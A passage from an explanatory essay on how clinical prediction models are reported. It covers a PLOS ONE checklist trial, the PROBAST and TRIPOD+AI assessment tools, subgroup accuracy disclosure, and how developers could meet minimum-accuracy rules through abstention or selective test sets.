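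A randomised trial at the journal *PLOS ONE*, published in 2019, had more discouraging results. The journal asked for a completed reporting checklist for some animal studies, chosen at random. No paper complied fully with the guideline, whether or not the journal had asked for a checklist. This suggests that asking for a checklist achieves little unless somebody compares the answers with the paper.

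Poor reporting also makes the assessment tools harder to use. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* (2026), a review of models for a dangerous complication of pregnancy, relied mainly on the older version of PROBAST. Many of the studies did not describe how they had prevented leakage or checked calibration, so the reviewers expected a full assessment with the new version to be "dominated by underreporting". *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a scoring system that will let researchers measure whether reporting improves under the new checklist, but not whether the models improve.

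Still, disclosure can help patients without any change to the model. A hospital that sees the 82% and the 70% in separate columns may decide to order a CRP test for everyone with a cough and fever. If the model were then as accurate for the patients who now go untested as it is for the others, overall accuracy would rise from 79.6% to 82%. The Danish hospitals that began to record cancer stage in fixed fields made a similar change, and a pooled score would not have shown the need for either change.

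Disclosure alone gives a developer little reason to fix a weak model if buyers don't read the figures. A regulator could instead require a minimum, such as 85% accuracy in every group, but developers could meet it without improving the model. The invented model reaches 86% for the new hospital's patients with a CRP result because it abstains on 12% of them. The developer could avoid reporting the 79% for patients without CRP by leaving them out of the test set. A minimum accuracy therefore needs a limit on abstentions and a rule about which patients the developer has to include.
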